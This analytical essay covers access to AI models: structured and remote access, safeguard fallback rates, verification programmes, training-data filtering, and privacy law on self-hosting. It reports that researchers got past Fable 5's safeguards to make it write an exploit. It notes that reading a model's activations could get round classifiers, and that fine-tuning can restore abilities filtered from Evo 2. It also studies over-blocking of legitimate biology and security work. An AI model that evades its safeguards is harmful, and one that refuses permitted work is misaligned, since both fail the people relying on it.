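Publishing the weights of a very large model may help fewer scientists than these figures suggest. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, even though developers had released much better open models. Cost and engineering difficulty are likely reasons. Just loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over several machines. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats computing infrastructure as part of access, because weights are of little use to someone who cannot run them.

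### Is structured access enough?

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explores other ways to pursue the aims of open release. With structured access, a developer gives particular researchers particular kinds of access but keeps control of the model, and can withdraw that access if it causes harm.

A company can give researchers more through an API than it gives ordinary customers, such as a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic let outside evaluators test versions of its new model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI models, access to GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails before release, according to the discussion beneath the 2026 essay *Model access for third-parties*. This access lets evaluators measure what a model can do, but not necessarily see its activations or weights.

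This access is uneven. The essay's author doubted that safeguards were holding back outside safety researchers, but several of them disagreed in the comments. One said that cybersecurity filters had become a major problem for their work on controlling AI systems, even on Opus 4.8. Another reported that Apollo, which evaluates AI models, could not use Fable without its strict limits on AI development. A METR researcher wrote that always working under those limits would harm METR's ability to measure AI research skills. These are individual accounts from the weeks after the launch, and they do not show how common the problem was.

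Researchers who use such an API also depend on the company's continued goodwill. OpenAI changed its fine-tuning API twice while Miller and colleagues were working on their report, and the second change cut the data limit from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes. Some participants in the discussion thought evaluators should keep special access confidential, so that companies would not get requests from everyone else. Others replied that this would stop evaluators from complaining publicly when they lacked the access they needed.

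The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers study a model's internals without running the model themselves. They use a software package called NNsight to write an experiment on their own computer, marking where they want to read or change the model's calculations. NNsight sends the experiment as a set of instructions to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. The server carries out the instructions as the model runs and returns the values the researcher asked to keep. Many researchers can share one copy of the model, which spreads the cost.

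Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate the method on Llama 3.1 8B. When they raise the activity of three neurons, the model completes a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". The software can also update the weights and calculate gradients, which measure how small changes in a model would affect its output. In *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF lists the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 among the available models and offers to load checkpoints on request. NDIF says access requires only a free key. This allows far more than an ordinary API does and removes much of the hardware problem.

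However, the models on NDIF are open, so the service depends on developers releasing weights. So does part of a service that Argonne National Laboratory launched in May 2026 to give US Department of Energy researchers remote access to AI models (Nextgov, *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service*, 2026). The catalogue from the laboratory's computing facility, ALCF (2026), includes Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models. Open release therefore helps even scientists who never download a model, because a public institution can host it for them.

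A company could offer remote inspection of a closed model in the same way. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a way to study and customise a large model without holding its weights. But companies have commercial reasons to limit what outsiders see, as Miller and colleagues note, and Kembery and colleagues warn that access to one part of a model may let users work out another part. Fable adds a further difficulty because its weights contain Mythos's capabilities. A researcher who could read Fable's activations or outputs before the classifiers acted might obtain the information the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic would have to vet those researchers, or screen their experiments as well as their requests.

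Companies may eventually build such tools for their own use. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* argued that they will want to rely less on trusting their employees, so they will need internal fine-tuning services that resist misuse and leak little. Offering the same services to outside researchers would then be cheaper.

A developer could instead give copies of the weights to approved researchers, as Özcan and colleagues propose for some frontier models. These researchers could do everything described above except study training data and checkpoints, and the developer could not change their copy mid-project. Apart from the risk of leaks, the main drawback is that scientists outside the group would have to apply for access before checking the results. The licence would probably also forbid sharing altered models, so other teams could not build directly on work such as NVIDIA's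 compressed Mistral model.

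## What do legitimate users lose when the public version is weaker?

Weakening the public version of a model mainly affects people whose ordinary work resembles what the developer wants to prevent, such as virologists, drug chemists and penetration testers. Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. How much these users lose depends on how often the restrictions interrupt their work and how good the available substitute is.

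### What an average fallback rate hides

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop (The Hacker News, 2026), so across all users, the classifiers interrupted harmless work in an even smaller share of sessions.

Biologists had a very different experience from most users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Biology accounts for a small share of what people ask, so most queries could be unaffected by this block.

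Suppose a service handles 10,000 sessions a day, 200 of them from professional biologists. If 95% of the biologists' sessions and 1% of the other 9,800 involve a fallback, the total is 190 plus 98, or 288 sessions, which is 2.9% of all sessions. The developer can truthfully report a rate below 5%, while biologists lose the model in 19 sessions out of 20. A profession that accounts for 2% of sessions can never add more than two percentage points to the overall rate, even if the model answers none of its questions.

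These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a rate for each profession would be more informative than an overall one. Counting by session also hides how serious an interruption is, since a session counts once whether the classifier stops one request or all of them. The fallback rate can even fall without anyone gaining access, because when frustrated users leave, their sessions drop out of the calculation. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, so a biologist whose questions kept going to Opus had little reason to stay with Fable.

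### What biologists got back in August

To reduce the false alarms, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should stop and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

Most of the benefit went to students and people with everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means. Healthcare professionals also got more help with clinical tasks. But Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

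An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks might not help researchers at all. If patients and students accounted for 850 of every 1,000 fallbacks and researchers for the other 150, the developer could achieve the whole reduction by eliminating only the fallbacks for patients and students.

Better classifiers can solve only part of the problem. Anthropic blocks clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones, plus a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but close to dual-use. The company can narrow this margin as the classifier becomes more precise, but that doesn't help a researcher whose question is dual-use, because the classifier is meant to block it. A count of false positives may therefore leave out the professionals who lose most.

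Dual-use work of this kind is common in medicine. Anthropic cites live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic defends the broad block by arguing that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists could still use the Opus models they already had, so in June they were no worse off than before, but they fell behind colleagues in other fields and later behind competitors with approved access. The block also contrasted awkwardly with Anthropic's marketing. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the company had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and that AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned it would reroute questions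 about biological and chemical research.

### How much better the full version is at biology

Anthropic's results with the restricted version give some idea of what other biologists are missing. In blinded comparisons, the company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design around ten times faster.

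Two outside organisations ran laboratory tests on proteins that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had designed to bind to 12 chosen targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with 10–15% typically in the field.

Of these results, the comparison of hypotheses is the best evidence of what users lose with a fallback, because it tested Mythos against the class of model that public users get instead. The protein results compare Mythos with human experts or with the field as a whole, so they do not show how much worse Opus would have done.

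More recent figures suggest that safeguards may matter more than the choice of model. On a 24-hour test of binder design, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A biologist with only public access gets neither, because Fable 5.2 sends flagged biology requests to the older Opus 5.

### Security work and ordinary coding

Security professionals lost some access to Fable's abilities, then regained part of it. DIGIT reported that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then added a stricter classifier in July. The company noted that other models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Legitimate users therefore face more false alarms from a classifier that restricts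 an ability attackers could, at least in these cases, find elsewhere.

Fable 5.1, released in September, reversed some of this. Anthropic began to let users search for vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. It told users of Claude Code, its programming agent, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of that reduction comes from allowing work it had previously blocked, not from better recognition of harmless requests. Anthropic also measured the reduction against Fable 5's previous safeguards, which it had tightened in July, so some of the reduction may only have undone that change.

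Fable 5.1 continued to redirect requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and searches for flaws in compiled programs. This affects defenders as well as attackers. A security team that suspects a flaw often writes an exploit to confirm it and to persuade the software's maintainers to fix it. The team can use Fable 5.1 to find the flaw but must use another model to write the exploit. A company that wants to check software it has bought may have only the compiled program, so it cannot use Fable 5.1 even to look for flaws.

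Programmers outside security also get weaker results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two share their weights, so any difference not due to chance comes from the safeguards. The safeguards also intervened during OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, where Anthropic counted the affected tasks as failures. An interruption that would spoil one answer in a chat can make an automated agent fail its whole task.

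In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on its public models as conservative and said that they block most cyber work. Fable 5.2's cybersecurity fallback is still Opus 4.8. The main model has improved twice since June, so security professionals probably lose more capability in a fallback now than they did at launch.

### When the ability is missing from the weights

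When a developer weakens a model by filtering its training data, the effect on legitimate users depends on how much of the ability the model can learn from other sources.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. Defenders who upgraded from the previous model, which scored 33%, still gained far more than they lost to the filtering.

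Filtering had a much larger effect on Evo 2, a DNA model that Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The team trained it on trillions of letters of DNA and published the weights, code and training data. As a safety measure, they trained it without viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. In tests, the model predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly, and it was little better than chance at judging how mutations would affect the proteins of viruses that infect humans.

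One likely reason for the difference is that hacking draws on general programming knowledge, which Moonshot had to keep so that its model could write software. A DNA model has fewer other sources from which to learn how a human virus is built.

The rule for Evo 2 also covers far more than dangerous viruses. It applies to crop viruses, which plant scientists study to protect harvests, and to adeno-associated viruses, which many gene therapies use to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Anthropic used adeno-associated viruses to illustrate its dual-use problem. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how changes to the virus would affect the assembly of its shell, which could help gene therapy but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic can let an approved gene therapist use that ability, but everyone who downloads Evo 2 gets a model with the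 same gap.

A gap in a model's weights may also be harder to notice than a fallback, which Anthropic's apps announce. Evo 2 can score a mutation in a human virus just as it can one in a bacterium, and a researcher who had not read about the data excluded from its training might trust the viral score.

On the other hand, people who have the weights can try to restore the missing abilities. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting related viruses it had not seen. It also gained some ability to recognise immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus, scoring 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both virologists and attackers can recover part of the loss this way without anyone's approval.

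### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

Scientists sometimes respond to a restricted tool by building their own. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that attach to them, which is useful for designing drugs. Abramson, Adler, Dunger and colleagues (2024) described it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* in May 2024, but DeepMind did not release the code or the weights then.

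When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, outside scientists could use it only through a free web server, which limited the number of predictions per day and prohibited commercial use. The server also offered only a fixed list of small molecules, so chemists could not use it to predict how a newly designed drug would bind to a protein. Meanwhile, DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the full model to develop drugs.

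Structural biologists protested in an open letter that they could not properly check or build on the published AlphaFold 3 results. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and began giving the weights to academic researchers who applied for them, still for non-commercial use only. By then several teams had spent months building their own versions. That same month, Wohlwend, Corso, Passaro and colleagues (2024) presented *Boltz-1*, an open model that companies could use freely, and reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's.

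Academic scientists waited about six months for the full tool, and several teams spent time and computing power duplicating it. DeepMind had commercial reasons for the restriction as well as safety concerns, so only part of this loss came from preventing misuse. The duplication also gave drug companies open models, which DeepMind's licence would not have given them.

Biologists and security teams without access to Mythos are in a weaker position than scientists who wanted to rebuild DeepMind's protein model. DeepMind had published a detailed description of its method, and a public archive held most of the protein structures needed for training. Anthropic hasn't published its method or training data for Mythos, and few outside organisations could afford to repeat the training. These users must apply for approval or wait for a comparable open model.

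### Applying for cybersecurity access

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programmes for security professionals. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to a group of organisations that protect the most critical software. The Cyber Verification Program offered other vetted professionals some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards, but not Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic divided the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. The terms below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

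| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
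| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |

Defense Access is fairly easy to get. Individuals, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, need a paid account and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their registration details, describe their security work, and confirm that their staff use multi-factor authentication and that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, login rules will be stricter and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys.

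Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. An organisation must confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and restricts outgoing network traffic. It must also prove that offensive testing is part of its normal work. A penetration testing firm can do this with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, publish information about its services, and provide a recent redacted report, contract or client reference.

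An in-house team must also document the company's security programme, for example with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an audit report or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for a year. Large banks and software companies probably have such documents already. A hospital that wants to test its own network may first have to pay for them, or hire an approved outside firm.

Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Those who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The guide gives no approval or refusal rates, so a small firm has little basis for judging its chances before gathering the evidence.

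Approved users still face obstacles. Anthropic warns that they may meet refusals and blocks on permitted work. An organisation's administrators must assign access to particular groups or workspaces, and in Anthropic's developer console every administrator counts towards the limit on users. If the organisation exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data, which some organisations cannot do.

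Users who are approved for access gain a lot even without Mythos. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test, and that Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 81.3%. The company has approved access to both models under the same programme, so a security team can use the cheaper one for much of its work.

Legitimate users also lose time. A vetted security firm outside Project Glasswing had to wait until at least 6 October to apply for a Mythos model under the expanded programme, about four months after Mythos 5 launched on 9 June. Epoch AI's average gap between closed and open models is about as long, so slow approval may use up much of the head start that defenders are supposed to get.

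### Applying for access in the life sciences

Biologists waited longer for a much smaller scheme. At launch in June, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers and companies could join a trusted access programme in the coming weeks. On 27 August, eleven weeks later, it said it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. It also said that other researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus-class models.

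During the same period, Anthropic was encouraging scientists to use Claude by offering a discounted plan to principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, and research credits worth up to $50,000 per project. A separate grant programme for rare disease research provided credits for Opus and other public models approved for use in biology. Anthropic told applicants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Financial support therefore did not guarantee biologists access to the best model.

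The access scheme is now called the Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biological work, while the other safeguards stay in place. Researchers whose legitimate work is affected can apply. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it expected to open enrolment to more scientists soon.

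OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted version for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's governance, biosafety and security controls before granting access. A university laboratory without a service agreement does not qualify, even if it has good biosafety procedures and its research is harmless.

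### Who is left out

A user's country has been one of the clearest factors in who can use the restricted version. After the US government lifted its export controls in the summer, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June. DIGIT reported that international partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for access when Fable 5 returned to the public. In September, Mythos 5.1 was again available only to some US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible. During those months, a European power company faced the same kinds of attackers as an American one but could not use the same model against them.

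An organisation's size and type matter more under the October rules. An experienced penetration tester who works alone can apply as an individual, but individuals qualify only for Defense Access, which does not cover exploit development. A new consultancy without an accreditation or a credited discovery must wait until its registration is a year old.

Companies that sell security products face further limits, because approval covers only independent research and work on an organisation's own systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a company offers to customers. A consultancy may have its staff use Claude and deliver a report that they have reviewed. A company can also build a defensive product in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model, so a start-up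 cannot yet sell a security assistant based on the restricted version.

What a legitimate user can do with a model can also depend on the platform they use to reach it. In *Cyber blocks*, a discussion on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user complained that Anthropic's cyber restrictions stopped most of their prompts to Opus. Anthropic's application form sent the user back to Cursor, where someone replied that verification was still in development and would come first to enterprise teams. This is one person's experience from before the October changes. Third-party platforms can now give their users a link to apply, but users whose platform doesn't provide one must open an account elsewhere.

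These rules also affect competition between security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that a security company's advantage used to come from its staff, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on its access to models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw that access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm that builds its services around the restricted version therefore takes a risk it would not face with a model running on its own machines.

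## Why do some organisations need to run models on their own machines?

An organisation that uses a hosted model sends its text to another company's machines and relies on that company to keep the service running. Self-hosting avoids both. El Feghali and colleagues count the loss of self-hosting as a drawback where privacy matters, but organisations also self-host for other reasons. Privacy law forbids hosted services less often than medical researchers tend to suggest.

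### What US health privacy law requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how American healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that work for them handle patients' information. It allows them to use cloud services. The main condition set by the Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces the law, is that they have a "business associate agreement" with the cloud provider. This contract sets out what the cloud provider may do with the information and requires the provider to protect it.

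The hospital must also analyse the risks to the information. It may choose any type of cloud, including a public one shared with other customers, though the choice can affect the risk analysis and the terms of the contract. The provider is directly liable under HIPAA if it misuses the information, fails to safeguard it or fails to report a breach. The law firm ZwillGen (2016) noted that a company that stores encrypted records without holding the key is still a business associate, so encryption does not release the provider from these duties. A company that runs a language model normally has to process readable text, so its case for an exemption is even weaker.

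A hospital cannot rely on a vendor's certification of HIPAA compliance. According to HHS's *June 2017 OCR Cyber Newsletter* (2017), the department does not recognise private certifications, and each organisation must ensure its own compliance.

An American doctor therefore may not paste patients' notes into a chatbot whose maker has no such agreement with the hospital, but may use the same model under a suitable contract. If a developer refuses to sign an agreement for a particular model, HIPAA bars the hospital from using that service for patient records, but the hospital can look for another provider.

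### What EU data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a hospital uses a hosted model, the hospital is normally the controller and the model's provider is the processor.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *A Practical Guide to Controller-Processor Contracts* explains that a data controller must sign a binding contract with its processor, and may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection. The processor also needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, and Fieldfisher's *Article 28* shows that the UK has kept this rule in its own version of the law. If an AI developer runs its model on a cloud company's machines, a hospital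 using the model therefore has to approve both companies.

These rules assume that organisations will outsource. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) even supplies standard clauses for the contract.

Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires an additional safeguard, such as a Commission decision that the other country protects data adequately, or special contract terms. *HARISSA* (2026), a paper on running small models locally, cites this restriction as a reason to process clinical records on local machines. A hospital can also comply by choosing a provider that keeps the data in Europe. Even on its own servers, a hospital needs a specific justification for processing health data, such as providing medical care, and a written impact assessment for high-risk uses.

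### Where the law ends and an organisation's policy begins

Medical papers often blur the distinction between keeping data secure and keeping it on an organisation's own machines. A cloud provider's data centre can be a secure environment under both HIPAA and the GDPR. Yet *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* states that such laws often require sensitive data to remain in secure environments, and treats this as a difficulty for models available only in the cloud. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) states more accurately that a hospital that wants to process notes in an outside cloud needs institutional review, contractual safeguards and compliance with the rules.

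Many hospitals set themselves stricter rules than the GDPR does. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) cites the GDPR and the hospital's own requirements together when explaining that staff must sufficiently de-identify data before transferring it to outside machines. The GDPR does not generally require this when a processor works under a proper contract, so the stricter rule comes from the hospital.

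A hospital may have good reasons for such a policy. It remains responsible to its patients if the provider has a breach, and its legal department may be too small to judge or negotiate a technology company's terms. Doctors must follow the policy as they would a law, but the hospital's management can revise it without waiting for a legislature if a provider offers better terms.

Some objections apply only to particular products. A survey at a German university hospital, *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, says ChatGPT and similar tools can't be used for patient data because they train on customers' input. Business contracts can prohibit such training. Anthropic, for example, promises not to train new models on the business data it retains from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

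Providers can also change their terms in ways that some customers can't accept. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. It did this to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that the change had real downsides with customers. An organisation whose policy forbids vendors to keep copies of its data would have had to do without Fable 5, even if it could lawfully use the model.

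### Professional secrets, trade secrets and closed networks

Doctors and lawyers have duties of secrecy that are separate from data protection law. Germany's criminal code, for example, punishes them for revealing what patients or clients told them in confidence. Since 2017 it has let them share such information with outside service providers as far as the work requires, if they bind the provider to secrecy. As with HIPAA, the duty affects the choice of provider and the contract more than the choice between cloud and local machines.

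For trade secrets, the decision is mostly commercial. EU and US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a confidentiality agreement with the provider can be one of those steps. A chip designer may still refuse to upload its plans, because damages paid after a leak would not make the plans secret again. Its contracts with customers may also forbid it from sharing their material.

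A classified military network or the control network of a power station may have no link to the internet. Its users can't reach an ordinary hosted model under any contract, so someone has to install the model's weights inside the network. The users still don't have to own the machines, since cloud companies run isolated data centres for classified government work.

### Foreign governments

A European organisation that uses an American provider also has to consider American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored on a server in Frankfurt. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no American provider to receive such an order, although its own country's courts can still demand its records.

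A government can also cut off the service itself, as the United States did in June 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and switched off both models for everyone in response. According to Anthropic, the directive barred use of the models by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees, and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

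The directive followed the Amazon researchers' report on getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but if it is right, anyone who had downloaded Kimi could still do what had led the government to act against Fable.

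Access returned in stages. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, but Fable 5 remained restricted, as Constantin reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026). For a few days, approved defenders had Mythos 5, the restricted version, while nobody had Fable 5, the public one. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, after nearly 19 days. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer because Anthropic had not yet re-enabled it there.

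If an organisation had been running an open-weight model on its own servers, no outside company could have switched the model off, and no new classifier would have started blocking harmless coding requests in July.

However, that organisation would never have had Fable 5. Anthropic's customers had the better model for three days, lost it for 19 and could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime. A company could have got most of the protection it wanted against this kind of interruption by testing its software with a second provider's model and keeping that model ready as a substitute.

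Holding a licensed copy of Fable 5 might not have helped a hospital much. If Anthropic had installed the weights there under contract, the model would have kept working and Anthropic could not have switched it off. But an order against access by foreign nationals could have covered that copy too, and the hospital would then have had to keep its foreign doctors from using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality.

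Government orders of this kind are rare, but developers often change and retire hosted models. A hospital that has checked a model for clinical use must then check its replacement, as Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues point out in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026). If the hospital runs a local copy, it can decide when to change models.

### How well locally run models do hospital work

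Radiology departments have compared local and hosted models more directly than most users because they want to turn their large archives of written reports into data. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) at University Hospital Heidelberg had models fill in a 14-field form from CT reports on patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs. Mansuri and colleagues at Emory University had models work out from head CT reports whether bleeding in or around the brain was recent or old.

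Two studies at University Hospital Bonn set harder tasks. Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, asked models to rewrite reports for patients. Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of structured output constraints*, gave models doctors' short scan requests and asked the models to choose the type of scan, the body part, whether to use contrast dye and the urgency.

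| Study | Test data | Best local model | Best hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink and colleagues | 2,923 real reports | Falcon3-10b: F1 score 0.98 | GPT-4.1-mini: F1 score 0.98 |
| Mansuri and colleagues | 100 real reports | Gemma-3-12B, fine-tuned: F1 score 0.845 | GPT-4o: F1 score 0.850 |
| Proff and colleagues | 60 fictional reports | Llama-3-70b: potentially harmful errors in 5 reports | GPT-4o: potentially harmful errors in none |
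| Bahaaeldin and colleagues | 100 requests modelled on real ones | gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B: all four choices right in 41% | GPT-5-Thinking: all four choices right in 76% |

The local models matched the hosted ones at extracting facts, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds. A perfect score is 1. The Heidelberg reports followed a template, which makes extraction easier. Falcon3-10b was also the best of 18 open-weight models, while only four OpenAI models were tested. The Emory test included five reports of one kind of bleeding and six of another, so its scores could easily shift with a different sample.

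The Emory team also relied on a hosted model to label its training data. Without fine-tuning, Gemma-3-12B scored only 0.667. The team improved it by training it on 2,000 real, de-identified reports that GPT-4o had labelled. Training it on reports that GPT-4o had made up did not improve it. A hospital that is not allowed to send out even de-identified reports would need its own doctors to label them.

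The gap between local and hosted models widened when the task required judgement. In the Bonn scan study, they were close on the type of scan and the part of the body, but GPT-5-Thinking got the urgency right in 80% of cases, against 51% for gpt-oss-120b and 54% for Qwen3-235B. Part of its lead depended on free-form answers. When the researchers required a fixed format, as hospital software would, GPT-5-Thinking fell to 53% and the best local model scored 41%. In the rewriting study, lay readers found Llama's versions about as clear as GPT-4o's but had no way to spot the errors.

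University Hospital Basel found a similar pattern with local models. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with human coders on 300 German cancer reports. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, correctly identified whether metastases were present in 97.6% of cases, compared with 98.4% for the human coders. It scored 78.3% on whether the cancer was responding to treatment, compared with 86.0% for the coders.

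Very small machines limit the choice of model further. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran two models on an ordinary office laptop in Mainz and showed the models' advice to specialists who were deciding on treatment for 17 patients. One model pointed out a finding that nobody had followed up, and the specialists amended their recommendation. They also judged the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other.

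All four comparisons with hosted models used models from 2024 and 2025, so they do not show how much a hospital would gain from Fable 5.2 today. Open-weight models have also improved since then. In October 2026, Weng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, found GPT-5.3 Chat only slightly better than the open-weight Gemma 4 at recognising when a report denies a finding (0.974 against 0.957), though they used both through an API.

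A hospital that relies on open-weight models is at a disadvantage because the best ones are a few months behind the best closed models, and it may be unable to run the best ones. The Basel team had a server with eight modern graphics processors but limited itself to models of up to 120 billion weights, because much larger ones did not suit its local set-up.

### A hospital's own service, and how common such services are

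University Hospital Bonn runs large language models on its own server, which has eight older graphics processors, and the service is now open to more than 10,000 employees (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026, *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*). In a one-week pilot in July 2025, 22 radiologists used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on this server. They rated it highly for translating and correcting reports. Drafting conclusions from findings led to the most reports of serious errors, with three of the 16 radiologists who tried it noticing at least one.

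The hospital needed several internal approvals before staff could enter patients' names and records. The information security officer carried out a live audit. The works council, which represents employees, insisted that use remain voluntary and that the hospital collect no usage statistics to monitor staff. Employees must complete a course on AI before they can log in.

The data protection officer required an assessment of the system and let it store chats for at most 30 days. Anthropic also keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, so a hospital that accepts its own 30-day storage but refuses Anthropic's is objecting to who holds the data.

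Hospitals other than Bonn's also run models on their own machines. The local service at the other German university hospital had 322 users, and 64 of the 91 who responded to the survey rated its reliability and speed highly. *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* mentions Japanese hospitals that use models on internal servers to help write medical documents.

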